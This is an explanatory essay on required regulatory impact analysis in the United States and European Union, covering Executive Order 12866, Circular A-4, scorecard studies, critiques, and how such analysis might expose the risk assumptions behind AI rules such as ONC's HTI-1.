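# Required regulatory impact analysis as a way to expose the assumptions behind AI rules

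## How required impact analysis works in the United States and the European Union

A regulatory impact analysis is a published study of the need for a proposed rule, the alternatives, and the rule's costs and benefits. Most US federal agencies must write one before they adopt an expensive rule. The European Commission must do a similar study, called an impact assessment, for the laws it proposes. The study usually centres on a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the rule's expected gains and losses, in money where possible. One of several arguments for requiring these studies is openness, because a regulator who has to publish the calculation also has to publish its assumptions, and anyone who thinks they are wrong can challenge them.

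The duty to analyze a rule's impacts can also apply to rules about artificial intelligence. In late 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies software for patient records, finished a rule called HTI-1. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* describes it as the first to require transparency about AI and other predictive algorithms in certified software, which supports the care delivered by more than 96% of hospitals. Developers had to disclose 31 facts about each tool, covering how they had built, validated and maintained it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). ONC had to show the public an analysis of the rule's impacts before it could impose these requirements.

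Most of the answer lies in Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed on September 30, 1993, and which is still in force.

### Which rules need a full analysis

Under *Executive Order #12866*, as posted by ASPE, the US health department's planning office, an agency should assess the costs and benefits of any rule and adopt it only if the benefits justify the costs. If the rule is a "significant regulatory action", the agency must also send the draft and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews such rules before publication.

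A rule can be significant because it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or may materially harm a sector, jobs, public health or the like. It can also be significant because it conflicts with another agency's work, changes the budgetary effect of grants or entitlements, or raises novel legal or policy issues. Only the $100 million effect or the material harm triggers the full analysis, in which the agency must quantify the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives as far as feasible. An AI rule may well raise novel issues without meeting either of those criteria, and then OIRA can review it but the agency has to do only the shorter assessment.

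The dollar threshold was $100 million from 1993 until April 2023, when President Biden raised it to $200 million and added an adjustment every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order 14094*), returning the threshold to $100 million. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) still used that amount on July 19, 2026. ONC therefore finished HTI-1 when the threshold was $200 million, but any attempt to repeal it now would be subject to the $100 million threshold.

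Few rules reach this stage. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports that OIRA reviewed 449 rules in 2025 and classed 98 of them as economically significant. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) reports that agencies published 234 final rules in October 2026, of which only 12 were flagged as "significant".

### What goes into the analysis

An agency must first explain why a rule is needed by identifying the problem and saying how serious it is. The problem is usually a market failure, such as pollution that harms bystanders, a monopoly, or buyers who know less than sellers. HTI-1 most naturally fits the last of these, since a doctor who sees a risk score on a screen cannot tell how the developer arrived at it. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, told agencies not to assume that a market failure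 exists or that a single intervention would correct it.

The agency next sets a baseline, its forecast of the world without the rule. Some developers would have disclosed part of the information anyway, so the agency should not count that part as a benefit of the rule. Agencies may present several baselines when the forecast is uncertain, and Clark considers figures without a clear baseline generally inappropriate.

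Then the agency compares alternatives, which always include not regulating. Others might be a stricter or looser version of the rule, a fee, a tradable permit, or a duty to inform customers instead of a ban. An agency may also assess options that its statute forbids, so that readers can see what the statute itself costs.

Agencies have to count more than the obvious costs and benefits. Disclosure rules are tricky, as Clark notes in a footnote, because information about safety makes people safer only if someone acts on it, say by changing a practice. Acting also costs money, so an agency that claims the safety benefit must count the cost of the action as well as the cost of the paperwork. For HTI-1, that would mean counting the hours developers spend on the 31 disclosures and the time clinicians spend reading them and switching tools.

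Agencies must also present the important uncertainties, for example by stating how probable an effect is. Above $1 billion a year in effects, the budget office's guidance on writing these analyses, Circular A-4, requires a formal quantitative treatment of uncertainty. (The Biden administration rewrote the Circular in 2023, and the Trump administration went back to the 2003 text in 2025.)

### A small example

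Suppose carbon monoxide from portable generators kills 10 people a year, and an agency is considering a rule that would make every manufacturer fit a sensor that shuts the engine off. Some manufacturers have already started to fit the sensor, so the agency's baseline is the 8 deaths a year it expects without the rule. With the rule, it expects 4 deaths a year, so it can credit the rule with saving 4 lives a year rather than 6. The sensors cost $300 million, all of it at the start, and the benefits run for ten years.

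The agency converts lives saved into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what a person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $10 million. American agencies have lately used somewhat higher figures. At $10 million per life, the sensors' benefit is $40 million a year, or $400 million over the decade.

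But most of that benefit arrives later, and a benefit in ten years is worth less than the same benefit today. Agencies account for this with a discount rate, the annual percentage by which they mark down future amounts, and show results at 3% and at 7%. According to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, 3% represents the rate at which people trade consumption now against consumption later, and 7% represents the average pre-tax return on private capital, which society gives up if compliance spending displaces investment.

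Net benefit is what remains when the agency subtracts discounted costs from discounted benefits:

| Lives credited to the rule | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a year (baseline of 8 deaths) | +$100 million | +$41 million | −$19 million |
| 6 a year (baseline of 10 deaths) | +$300 million | +$212 million | +$121 million |

Every cell in the table describes the same sensor. With the correct baseline, the rule has a net benefit at a 3% discount rate and a net loss at 7%, while a careless baseline makes it appear beneficial at any discount rate. If the value of a statistical life were $11 million, the loss at 7% would become a gain of about $9 million. To check an agency's finding of a $41 million net benefit, a reader therefore needs the baseline, the discount rate and the value of a statistical life behind it.

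A net-benefit figure leaves out two things. The first is who gains and who loses, since money that moves from one person to another cancels out in the total. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who want tax and benefit rules exempted from OIRA's requirement because redistribution is often the point of such rules. The second is any benefit that the analysis describes in words but doesn't quantify. The 2023 version of OMB's *Circular No. A-4* warns that monetized net benefits alone can mislead when important effects have no dollar value. An agency in that position can still run a break-even analysis, which shows how large the rule's benefits would have to be to cover its costs.

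### Review, comment and the courts

The agency sends the draft rule and its analysis to OIRA, whose staff circulate them to other departments and White House offices. OIRA has 90 days to finish its review. The budget director can extend this by 30 days, and the agency head can ask to extend it further. Crews puts the typical review at about two and a half months. OIRA can clear the draft, negotiate changes, or return it with a written explanation. Clark's list of reasons for a return includes weak analysis, standards that the analysis does not justify, and inconsistency with the President's policies, so the review is political as well as technical.

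OIRA can hold a rule back but cannot write it. The order does not change the agency's legal authority, and the President decides if OIRA and the agency cannot agree. Under the 1993 text, an agency may publish if the review period runs out and OIRA has not sent the draft back. Clark's version is stricter and lets agencies publish a significant rule only after OIRA has concluded its review.

The material stays inside the executive branch during the review. After the rule is published, the agency must release its analysis and identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion, and OIRA must release the documents the two exchanged.

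For most rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. This procedure is called notice and comment, and the 1993 order recommends a comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. ONC is now using it to undo parts of HTI-1. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal would remove 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and one of the revisions would delete the AI disclosures, which officials call a "model card". HHS, the health department, estimates that the package would save developers more than 1.4 million compliance hours in the first year. That estimate covers the whole package and does not show how much of the saving comes from the AI part. The California Attorney General (2026) commented in February, comparing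 the model card to a nutrition label.

Agencies can bypass this sequence by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment, or a direct final rule, which stands unless someone files a serious objection. They can also claim "good cause" to skip comment. Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues (2026) report in *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* that in October 2025 Clark pressed agencies to claim good cause when repealing rules they consider plainly unlawful, and promised to review such repeals within 14 days. They judge that impact analysis has mattered less than legal argument in the current administration's deregulation, even though the administration kept the 1993 order. Outsiders also get less warning of new rules. The order requires a regular public agenda of rules in preparation, but according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*,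 as of mid-2026 none had appeared since the spring 2025 edition.

The last stage is court, but the order creates no right that anyone can enforce there, so a company or campaign group cannot sue merely because an agency skipped or botched the required analysis. Challengers can instead ask a court to strike down the rule as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the agency relied on its analysis to justify the rule, flaws in the analysis weaken that justification. Some statutes also require analysis, such as the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, which covers effects on small businesses. Clark cites *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, to argue that agencies must consider costs by default. That is a broad reading, because the decision rested on the words "appropriate and necessary" in the Clean Air Act.

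### Who falls outside the duty

Congress does not have to analyze the impact of its statutes, because the 1993 executive order that requires impact analysis covers only agency rules. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what many bills would cost, but no general law makes Congress compare those costs with benefits before it votes. The President is also exempt, so an executive order can direct the whole government without any published analysis of its effects. The 1993 order is an example.

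Rules on a military or foreign affairs function are also exempt, except for procurement rules and rules on the import or export of non-defense goods and services. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions without those exceptions, so an export rule may need OIRA review and an impact analysis but no public comment. In an emergency, an agency must follow the order only as far as practicable.

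Until 2025, presidents also left a large gap in the order by excluding "independent regulatory agencies" such as the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose heads Congress had shielded from dismissal at will. President Trump brought them in with Executive Order 14215, which the Federal Register (2025) published that February, and they had to comply by April 21, 2025. The Federal Reserve is exempt for monetary policy but not for its regulation of banks. The change gained firmer legal ground on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld the firing of a Federal Trade Commissioner. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the vote was 6–3. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains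 that the ruling lets the President remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. The agencies' duty to analyze the impact of their rules still rests on an executive order, so a later president could narrow it again by issuing another.

### The European procedure

In the European Union, the Commission drafts laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend and adopt them. The duty to analyze impacts therefore applies to a proposal that the other two institutions may rewrite. The Commission's 2021 Better Regulation Guidelines set out the steps for this analysis.

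The EU process begins with a call for evidence, a short paper that describes the problem and the options under consideration and gives the public four weeks to respond. Larger initiatives also have a public consultation, which normally lasts twelve weeks. The department in charge then writes an impact assessment if it expects significant economic, social or environmental effects. The EU has no equivalent of the American $100 million threshold, so whether effects are "significant" is a matter of judgement. Like an American analysis, the assessment covers the problem, a baseline, a range of options and the effects of each. The standard discount rate is 3%. The department must also explain why the EU should act rather than its member states.

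The draft assessment goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body of Commission officials and outside experts set up in 2015. The Board judges the quality of the assessment, not whether the policy is wise, and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations, or a negative one. A proposal normally needs a positive opinion to go forward, and after a negative one the department must revise its draft and resubmit it. The Board can force delay and rewriting but has no veto, because even after a second negative opinion a vice-president of the Commission can put the proposal to the commissioners, who can adopt it. The Board has no power over what Parliament and the Council do afterwards.

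The Commission publishes the assessment and the Board's opinion together with the proposal, so the commissioners have already settled their position when outsiders first read the full assessment. This is the main difference from the American procedure, in which an agency publishes its analysis with a draft that it can still change and has to answer serious criticism before it finishes. In the EU, outsiders can comment for another eight weeks, and the Commission passes the comments on to Parliament and the Council, but critics now have to persuade these legislators. In a 2016 agreement, Parliament and the Council undertook to assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary.

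The Commission can also skip the assessment, for instance when a proposal is urgent, and is then supposed to publish its evidence within three months of the proposal. The Czech Republic challenged a 2017 firearms directive partly because the Commission had prepared no impact assessment for it. The Court of Justice upheld the directive in 2019, ruling that the EU's legislators can do without an assessment if they have enough other information to judge whether a measure is proportionate.

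## The argument that required analysis exposes assumptions, and how it has fared outside AI

People who defend required analysis disagree about a good deal, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a risky activity has to assume something about the risk: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how far the restriction would reduce it.
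2. If the regulator writes these assumptions down, other people can check them, catch errors and supply better data.
3. Some regulators would prefer not to write them down, so publication has to be a duty.
4. The published analysis becomes a record. Courts can test the agency's decision against the reasons it gave, and a later administration that wants to reverse the rule has to explain what it now sees differently.

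Hardly anyone disputes that regulators make assumptions about risk, even when they leave an activity alone. Researchers have published evidence on whether agencies write these assumptions down, whether anyone checks them, and whether courts and later administrations use the record.

*Transparency in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Cecot and Hahn 2019), by a law professor and an economist, illustrates the argument with a power-plant rule. In June 2019 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced the Obama administration's limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Its new analysis valued each ton of carbon dioxide cut by the harm avoided inside the United States, whereas the old one had counted harm worldwide. EPA also added a calculation that put a much lower value on cutting fine particulate matter (PM2.5), the tiny airborne particles that contribute to early deaths. Several scholars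 attacked the particle calculation. Cecot and Hahn point out that these scholars could do so because EPA had prepared and released an analysis.

### Different versions of the argument

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, emphasizes the effect of publicity on officials, writing in 2019 that transparency "can be a terrific nudge, and it often fuels change." He also thinks that officials and voters judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example of it, and that quantitative analysis corrects for the influence of recent news. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), he claims that cost-benefit analysis has often decided significant cases since 1981.

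Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore wrote *Retaking Rationality* (2008) for environmental groups, many of which had refused to engage with cost-benefit analysis. They thought this was a mistake, because industry had argued about the method's assumptions while environmentalists had not, and the assumptions had shifted against regulation as a result. On this view, publishing an analysis does little good until people on both sides use it. Livermore's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence* adds that a regular, public method also constrains the White House, because OIRA has to argue within it too, and agencies helped to write it. Most scholars instead see the analysis requirement as OIRA's tool for controlling agencies.

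Susan Dudley, who also once ran OIRA, cares most about neutrality. Dudley (2025) argues in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* that analysis should inform decisions, not make them. In her view, analysts should estimate the effects of each option, state their assumptions, and leave the value judgements to officials who can make them openly. She credits this restraint for the fact that the 1993 order has survived under presidents of both parties.

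Cecot argues in *Deregulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis and Regulatory Stability* that required analysis makes it hard for later administrations to justify sharp reversals. An agency that wants to undo a rule must analyze the costs and benefits of the change, often after companies and others have relied on the old policy. Cecot thinks this is good on balance, though she takes seriously the complaint that it is undemocratic because voters sometimes elect a president to change course.

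### What agencies actually publish

Required analysis exposes assumptions only if agencies write them down in a form that readers can use, and for a long time they mostly didn't. In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley scored 74 analyses of environmental rules from the Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations on a checklist of 76 yes-or-no items. About 70% of the analyses gave no figure for net benefits.

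Hahn and Tetlock (2008) report in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* that analyses from before the end of 1990 included 30.0 of the 76 items on average, and later ones 30.5, so a decade of practice had made almost no difference. Some of the gaps could have been filled without more science. Two analyses estimated how many lives a rule would save but gave no dollar benefit, although the agency only had to multiply by the value of a statistical life.

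Hahn and Tetlock also compare the American results with those of Andrea Renda, who in 2006 scored all 70 impact assessments that the European Commission had completed for major proposals by June 2005:

| Share of analyses that gave | US environmental rules (74) | European Commission (70) |
|---|---|---|
| A best estimate of total costs | 65% | 19% |
| A range for total costs | 34% | 13% |
| A best estimate of total benefits | 22% | 13% |
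| A range for total benefits | 26% | 3% |
| A best estimate of net benefits | 12% | 13% |
| A range for net benefits | 20% | 4% |

The two studies used different scorers and standards, so the comparison is rough. The Commission had also only just started, and it proposes laws at an early stage, when costs are harder to estimate. Still, almost every score fell from 2003 to 2005, though one might have expected scores to rise as the Commission learned. Renda's sample predates the Regulatory Scrutiny Board by a decade, so we can't use it to judge how much the Board has helped.

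A checklist records whether a number is present but not whether it is any good. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, tried to assess quality with its Regulatory Report Card, in which trained readers graded each analysis from 0 to 5 on criteria taken from the 1993 order and Circular A-4. Ellig and McLaughlin (2012), in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, used nine readers to grade the analyses of all economically significant rules that agencies proposed in 2008, including budget rules, which earlier studies had left out. They judged the average quality somewhat better than in those studies, but still not high and very uneven. Average scores were 3.53 for how easily the public could find the documents online, 2.85 for the data, and 2.44 for evidence that the agency had used the analysis. A weakness of this approach is that another team of readers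 might grade differently. Jerry Ellig kept the project going for six years with more than twenty other readers.

In the published version of the newest of these scorecards, Cecot and Hahn (2020) count 167 significant rules from executive agencies between October 2015 and September 2018. They scored only the 37 analyses, about 22%, that put a dollar value on at least some costs and some benefits, so their results describe the stronger analyses. Agencies had posted 84% of these by the time they proposed the rule, early enough for commenters to use them. The executive summaries, which are as far as most readers get, were weaker, with 67% giving the discount rates, 22% naming any model behind the figures, and 46% explaining how the analysis bore on the agency's decision. Cecot and Hahn also scored 13 analyses from independent agencies, which at that time had no duty under the order, and none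 of those summaries did any of the three. This is modest evidence that the duty matters.

### Objections and replies

In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued against cost-benefit analysis on moral grounds. Someone has to decide what a life is worth in dollars, and how much less a death in thirty years matters than a death today. They argued that these are moral choices, which a table of net benefits makes look like arithmetic. Amy Sinden, another critic, wrote of the method's "pretense of objectivity and scientific accuracy."

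The usual reply is that agencies make the choice whether or not they write it down. The shut-off sensor for portable generators costs $300 million and saves 40 lives over ten years. An agency that requires the sensor but refuses to put a price on life has still accepted a cost of $7.5 million for each life saved, and an agency that rejects it has decided that $7.5 million is too much. In both cases the public can't see the judgment, whereas a critic who sees a published value can call it too low and rerun the calculation. I find this reply persuasive up to a point, but publishing the value only helps readers who can find it, and a third of the summaries that Cecot and Hahn scored omitted even the discount rate.

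Wendy Wagner, a law professor, raised a different problem. In a 2009 study of EPA's Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to cut power-plant pollution that drifts across state lines, she concluded that the analysis was advocacy, written to defend a decision the agency had already made. The scorecards are consistent with her account. In Cecot and Hahn's sample, 92% of the executive-agency analyses found that monetized benefits exceeded monetized costs. However, the figure could also be that high because agencies quietly dropped the rules that failed.

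Defenders can concede that an analysis may only rationalize a decision, because even a rationalization commits the agency to reasons that outsiders can attack and gives the public an estimate of what the rule will cost. But Cecot and Hahn admit that when an agency did not rely on its analysis, criticism of the analysis is unlikely to change the rule. Courts judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave for it. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court refused to consider an analysis that EPA had prepared because EPA had said it was not relying on it. An agency can therefore publish an analysis without exposing its decision to criticism of that analysis.

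If an agency describes a benefit only in words, a reviewer may treat it as zero, or the agency may declare that it justifies the cost whatever its size. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued in 2016 that agencies should publish their best guess, however rough, and revise it as they learn. Critics worry that people will come to treat a made-up number as fact. Break-even analysis is a compromise that leaves readers to judge whether the unquantified benefit could be large enough to justify the cost. It works less well when the missing number is a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

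Another objection is that few people outside industry may read these documents. Robinson, who has worked on policy analysis for more than forty years, reports in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025) that even experienced analysts struggle to follow them. When the White House budget office asked for comments on its rewrite of Circular A-4 in 2023, it received 4,492, of which only 185 were unique and substantive. Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found in 2011 that industry had sent about four-fifths of the comments. Supporters of required analysis can reply that secrecy would favour industry even more. A trade association can get a meeting with an agency whether or not there is an analysis, while a small campaign group with one good economist can at least read a published one. Robinson would like agencies to hire technical editors and put all finished analyses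 in one public repository, which seems a cheap way to widen the audience.

Opponents of regulation can also use the demand for openness to stop rules. A 2017 bill in Congress would have barred EPA from relying on science that outsiders could not reproduce from public data, and in 2018 EPA proposed a similar rule. Critics believed the target was the 1993 Six Cities study, which linked fine particles to early death. Its researchers could not release the data because they had promised to keep participants' medical records confidential, although other scientists had replicated the result. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $250 million a year. Cecot and Hahn would require agencies to publish their own models and inputs, but not yet the raw data behind every study.

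### Whether analysis changes rules, and whether it proves right

The best-known success is leaded gasoline. The Reagan administration arrived in 1981 intending to scrap a rule that limited lead in fuel. EPA's economists then estimated what lead did to people and cars. Hahn and Tetlock list the benefits of tightening the rule over four years, in 1983 dollars:

- more than $18 billion from lower blood pressure in adults
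- almost $2 billion from less medical care and remedial teaching for children
- about $3 billion from less wear on exhausts and spark plugs
- about $600 million from cleaner exhaust, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded fuel

Analysts estimated that a tighter limit on lead in gasoline would cost refiners less than $2 billion, and the administration adopted a much tighter limit than the one it had inherited. The analysis made its assumptions open to challenge, as the transparency argument says it should. Anyone who doubted the link between lead and blood pressure could subtract the $18 billion in benefits that depended on it, and the remaining benefits of about $5.5 billion would still be nearly three times the cost. The analysts also found that letting refiners bank early reductions for later use would save another $200 million, so the analysis improved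 the rule's design as well as its strictness.

It is harder to show that this happens often. Hahn and Tetlock found little compelling evidence that analysis has had a large overall effect, though they could not rule one out. They took 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had put dollar values on most effects, and found that 14 would probably fail a cost-benefit test on the government's own numbers, with combined costs exceeding benefits by about $2.8 billion a year. Agencies published the unfavourable figures and adopted the rules anyway. This is not always a failure of the method, because a statute sometimes leaves an agency no choice. A study of finished rules also misses any proposal that officials abandoned after seeing the numbers, and I don't know of a good way to count those.

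Outsiders can estimate a law's costs and benefits even when the government doesn't have to, but their estimates tend to come late. In 1990 Congress passed a law on aircraft noise that forced airlines to replace 27% of their fleet, by value, earlier than planned. Congress had no obligation to publish an analysis first. In a paper published in 1999, three economists estimated the costs at $10 billion and the benefits at $5 billion, and proposed an alternative with a net benefit of $200 million.

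Publishing predictions also lets people check them later. In a 2000 paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. For EPA and workplace-safety rules, agencies underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution cut or each machine fixed about as often as they overestimated it. They overestimated total costs mainly because the rules achieved less than forecast, either because the agencies misjudged the baseline or because some firms did not comply. The agencies had therefore probably overestimated the benefits as well.

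Few people go back to check how rules turned out. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, examined how much retrospective studies reveal about the economic merit of federal rules and found a suitable study for only five rules, all from the highway safety agency. Hahn and Tetlock attribute the shortage to a lack of data and money, and to little interest from the agencies. They add that academics tend to pick rules that will make a publishable paper, which is a reason to be careful with the sample of 28.

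### A court case about a hidden model

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11. It justified the change with a cost-benefit analysis that depended on a model of how crash risk rises with time at the wheel. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the relevant parts of the rule in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007) because the agency never gave the public a chance to comment on how the model worked.

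So a court did enforce disclosure of an assumption about risk, the kind that matters most for AI. It relied on the right to comment under the Administrative Procedure Act, though, not on the executive order that requires the analysis. The challengers got a better explanation, but the agency restored the 11-hour limit through an interim final rule in December 2007 and made it permanent a year later.

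Nobody can be sure how a court will treat a weak analysis. Mannix and Dooling observe in *Codifying the Cost-Benefit State* that after almost fifty years of presidential orders, neither the White House nor Congress has written clear standards for judges to use in deciding whether an analysis is adequate.

### The dispute over the method in 2025 and 2026

OIRA's 2023 rewrite of Circular A-4, under Revesz, set off an argument about where value judgements belong. The rewrite replaced the 3% and 7% discount rates with a single default, 1.7% in the draft and 2% in the final version. At 2% the generator sensor has a net benefit of $59 million, and the analysis no longer shows the $19 million loss at 7%. The rewrite also let agencies apply distributional weights, which count a dollar to a poor household as more than a dollar to a rich one.

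Dudley objected to both changes on grounds of transparency. She argued that nobody knows the right discount rate well enough to use only one, so agencies should show a range, and that weights hide a moral judgement inside what readers take for a measurement. Ackerman and Heinzerling had made a similar criticism of the whole method, but Dudley draws the opposite conclusion. Supporters of weights answer that counting every dollar equally is also a moral judgement, and that the Circular told agencies to print the unweighted figures as well. Dudley also counted more than 70 places where the draft excused agencies with words like "feasible" or "appropriate", against fewer than 10 in the 2003 text. She warned that if the guidance looked partisan, the next administration would write its own, but that administration went back to the 2003 text instead.

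Robinson thought both camps overlooked that guidance does little unless agencies have people who can apply it. Agencies already ignored parts of the old Circular. The government employs only a small group of experienced regulatory economists, and in 2025 she could not tell how many would keep their jobs after the cuts to federal staff.

A larger fight, over air pollution, began on January 12, 2026, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). That day EPA issued a final rule for new gas turbines and announced in the accompanying analysis that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Those benefits make up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. EPA said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense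 of precision." According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), EPA promised to resume the estimates once its models met "rigorous" standards, and a spokesperson said the agency still considered the health effects.

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* answers EPA point by point. EPA had complained that it used to publish single estimates without ranges, but its software routinely produced ranges, and for deaths from particles it had reported separate results from two major studies. Panels of outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed these methods and supported them. Costs are uncertain too, but in the turbine analysis EPA discussed that uncertainty in six lines and still gave dollar figures for costs, while giving none for benefits.

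EPA's complaint applies more to its past publicity than to its past analyses. In the press release for its 2024 particle standard, EPA promised "up to" 4,500 fewer early deaths and "as much as" $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, both the top ends of the estimates. EPA was also right that many rules aimed at other pollutants had gotten most of their benefits from reducing particles. Dudley has long wanted agencies to report such side benefits separately, which would have met the concern without removing the figures.

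Revesz told the *New York Times* that ignoring health benefits was "anathema to the very mission of EPA," as Gizmodo's *EPA Will No Longer Factor Health Costs Into Rules* reports. He and the other critics could be specific because they had EPA's earlier numbers. This supports the transparency argument, since the published record made the omission obvious within days. But the duty to publish did not stop EPA from leaving the benefits out. Under the 1993 order, an agency that declares an effect infeasible to quantify has considerable discretion.

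Other critics think the method does not suit some rules. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, used three recent rules to show how badly standard analysis handles programs meant to move money to people who need it. In November 2026, Speck quoted Leiserson and Bryant's call to exempt such rules, though the two would still keep some economic analysis of them to help officials judge whether the compliance costs are worth paying. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) identifies a similar difficulty with rules whose effects are uncertain or depend on things outside the agency's control. Rules about advanced AI fall into this group.

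### Four questions for AI measures

Much of the case for AI rules concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage, and laws draw that line in different places. The expected benefit of a rule against such a risk depends on three quantities: the probability of the catastrophe, the size of the loss, and how far the rule would reduce the risk. A regulator who supports or opposes the rule has assumed something about each of them. The following questions apply to every American, European and state measure examined below:

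1. Was an analysis required? Many AI measures are statutes, presidential orders or voluntary agreements, and the argument for a duty to publish has no force where there is no duty.
2. Did the analysis state assumptions about the probability of a catastrophe, the loss, and how far the rule would reduce the risk? A compliance cost alone does not count, and neither does a paragraph about serious dangers.
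3. Did outsiders contest those assumptions? Opposing the measure is not enough. Someone has to have challenged a figure or a piece of reasoning in the analysis, or pointed out that one was missing.
4. Did the measure change as a result? Officials change AI rules for many reasons, including lobbying and elections, so there should be some sign that criticism of the analysis led to the change.

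## How American guidance handles disasters whose probability is unknown

An agency must write an analysis of any expensive rule meant to prevent a disaster, even if that disaster has never happened. In that case it has no past deaths to forecast from, as it would for a rule on portable generators. The instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4, which has a 2003 version and a 2023 version.

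### Which version applies

The version of Circular A-4 now in force dates from 2003, after the September 11 attacks, when the White House was writing security rules whose benefits nobody could measure. OMB's *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003) asked for public comments on guidelines for regulatory analysis, emerging risks, and better analysis of homeland security rules. OMB issued the guidelines as Circular A-4 that September. Fraas and Lutter identify the treatment of uncertainty and of discount rates as two of its main changes.

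The 2023 version of Circular A-4 took effect for proposed rules in March 2024 and for most final rules in January 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192. Section 6(b) directed the budget director to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the 2003 one, which OMB did on February 12 in memo M-25-15. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, has no later entry on Circular A-4. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026), by an economist who peer-reviewed the 2023 draft, also describes a return to the 2003 text.

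Under the same executive order, an agency must also name ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and keep the new costs within a budget. For fiscal year 2025, the total had to be "significantly less than zero". The budget counts costs but not benefits, so a rule that would prevent a larger disaster gets no extra room in it. Rules on national security, homeland security and foreign affairs are exempt from the budget, which gives an agency a reason to describe an AI rule as a security measure if it plausibly can.

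### Where the two versions differ

| Subject | 2003 version (in force) | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown probabilities | Scenarios without stated likelihoods | The same |
| Attitude to risk | Assume society is neutral toward risk, or explain why not | Allow for risk aversion where it matters |
| Time horizon | Long enough to cover all important effects | The same, plus a footnote on catastrophes and future generations |
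| Discount rate | 3% and 7%, with an optional lower rate for effects on later generations | 2% for thirty years, then a declining schedule |
| Irreversible effects | Mostly the value of delaying a costly decision | Also the cost of delaying protection |
| Effects abroad | Report them separately | May go into the main estimate |

The two versions nearly agree on unknown probabilities. An agency that cannot say how likely each outcome is may describe several plausible ones and explain in words which seems more likely. In 2023 OMB added that an agency should not leave out an effect merely because the estimate is very uncertain, and that a worst-case figure alone is of limited use. OMB also noted that an analysis may imply a probability distribution without stating it, and asked agencies to make such assumptions explicit.

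The difference over risk aversion is larger than it looks. People buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the expected loss, because a burned house would hurt them more than the premiums do. In 2023 OMB supplied a formula for this. If income falls to a fraction α of its usual level with probability p, the certain loss that is just as bad, as a share of income, is

1 − [p × α^(1−ε) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1−ε))

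where ε measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who already has a lot. OMB's default for ε, which it set for weighting incomes, was 1.4. Someone who earns $60,000 and has a 1% chance of losing half of it has an expected loss of $300, but by the formula should pay about $477 to be rid of the risk. If the possible loss is 90% of income, the expected loss is $540 and the payment is about $2,200. Under the 2003 text the agency would normally use $300 and $540, so the worse the disaster, the more the version in force understates what people would pay to avoid it.

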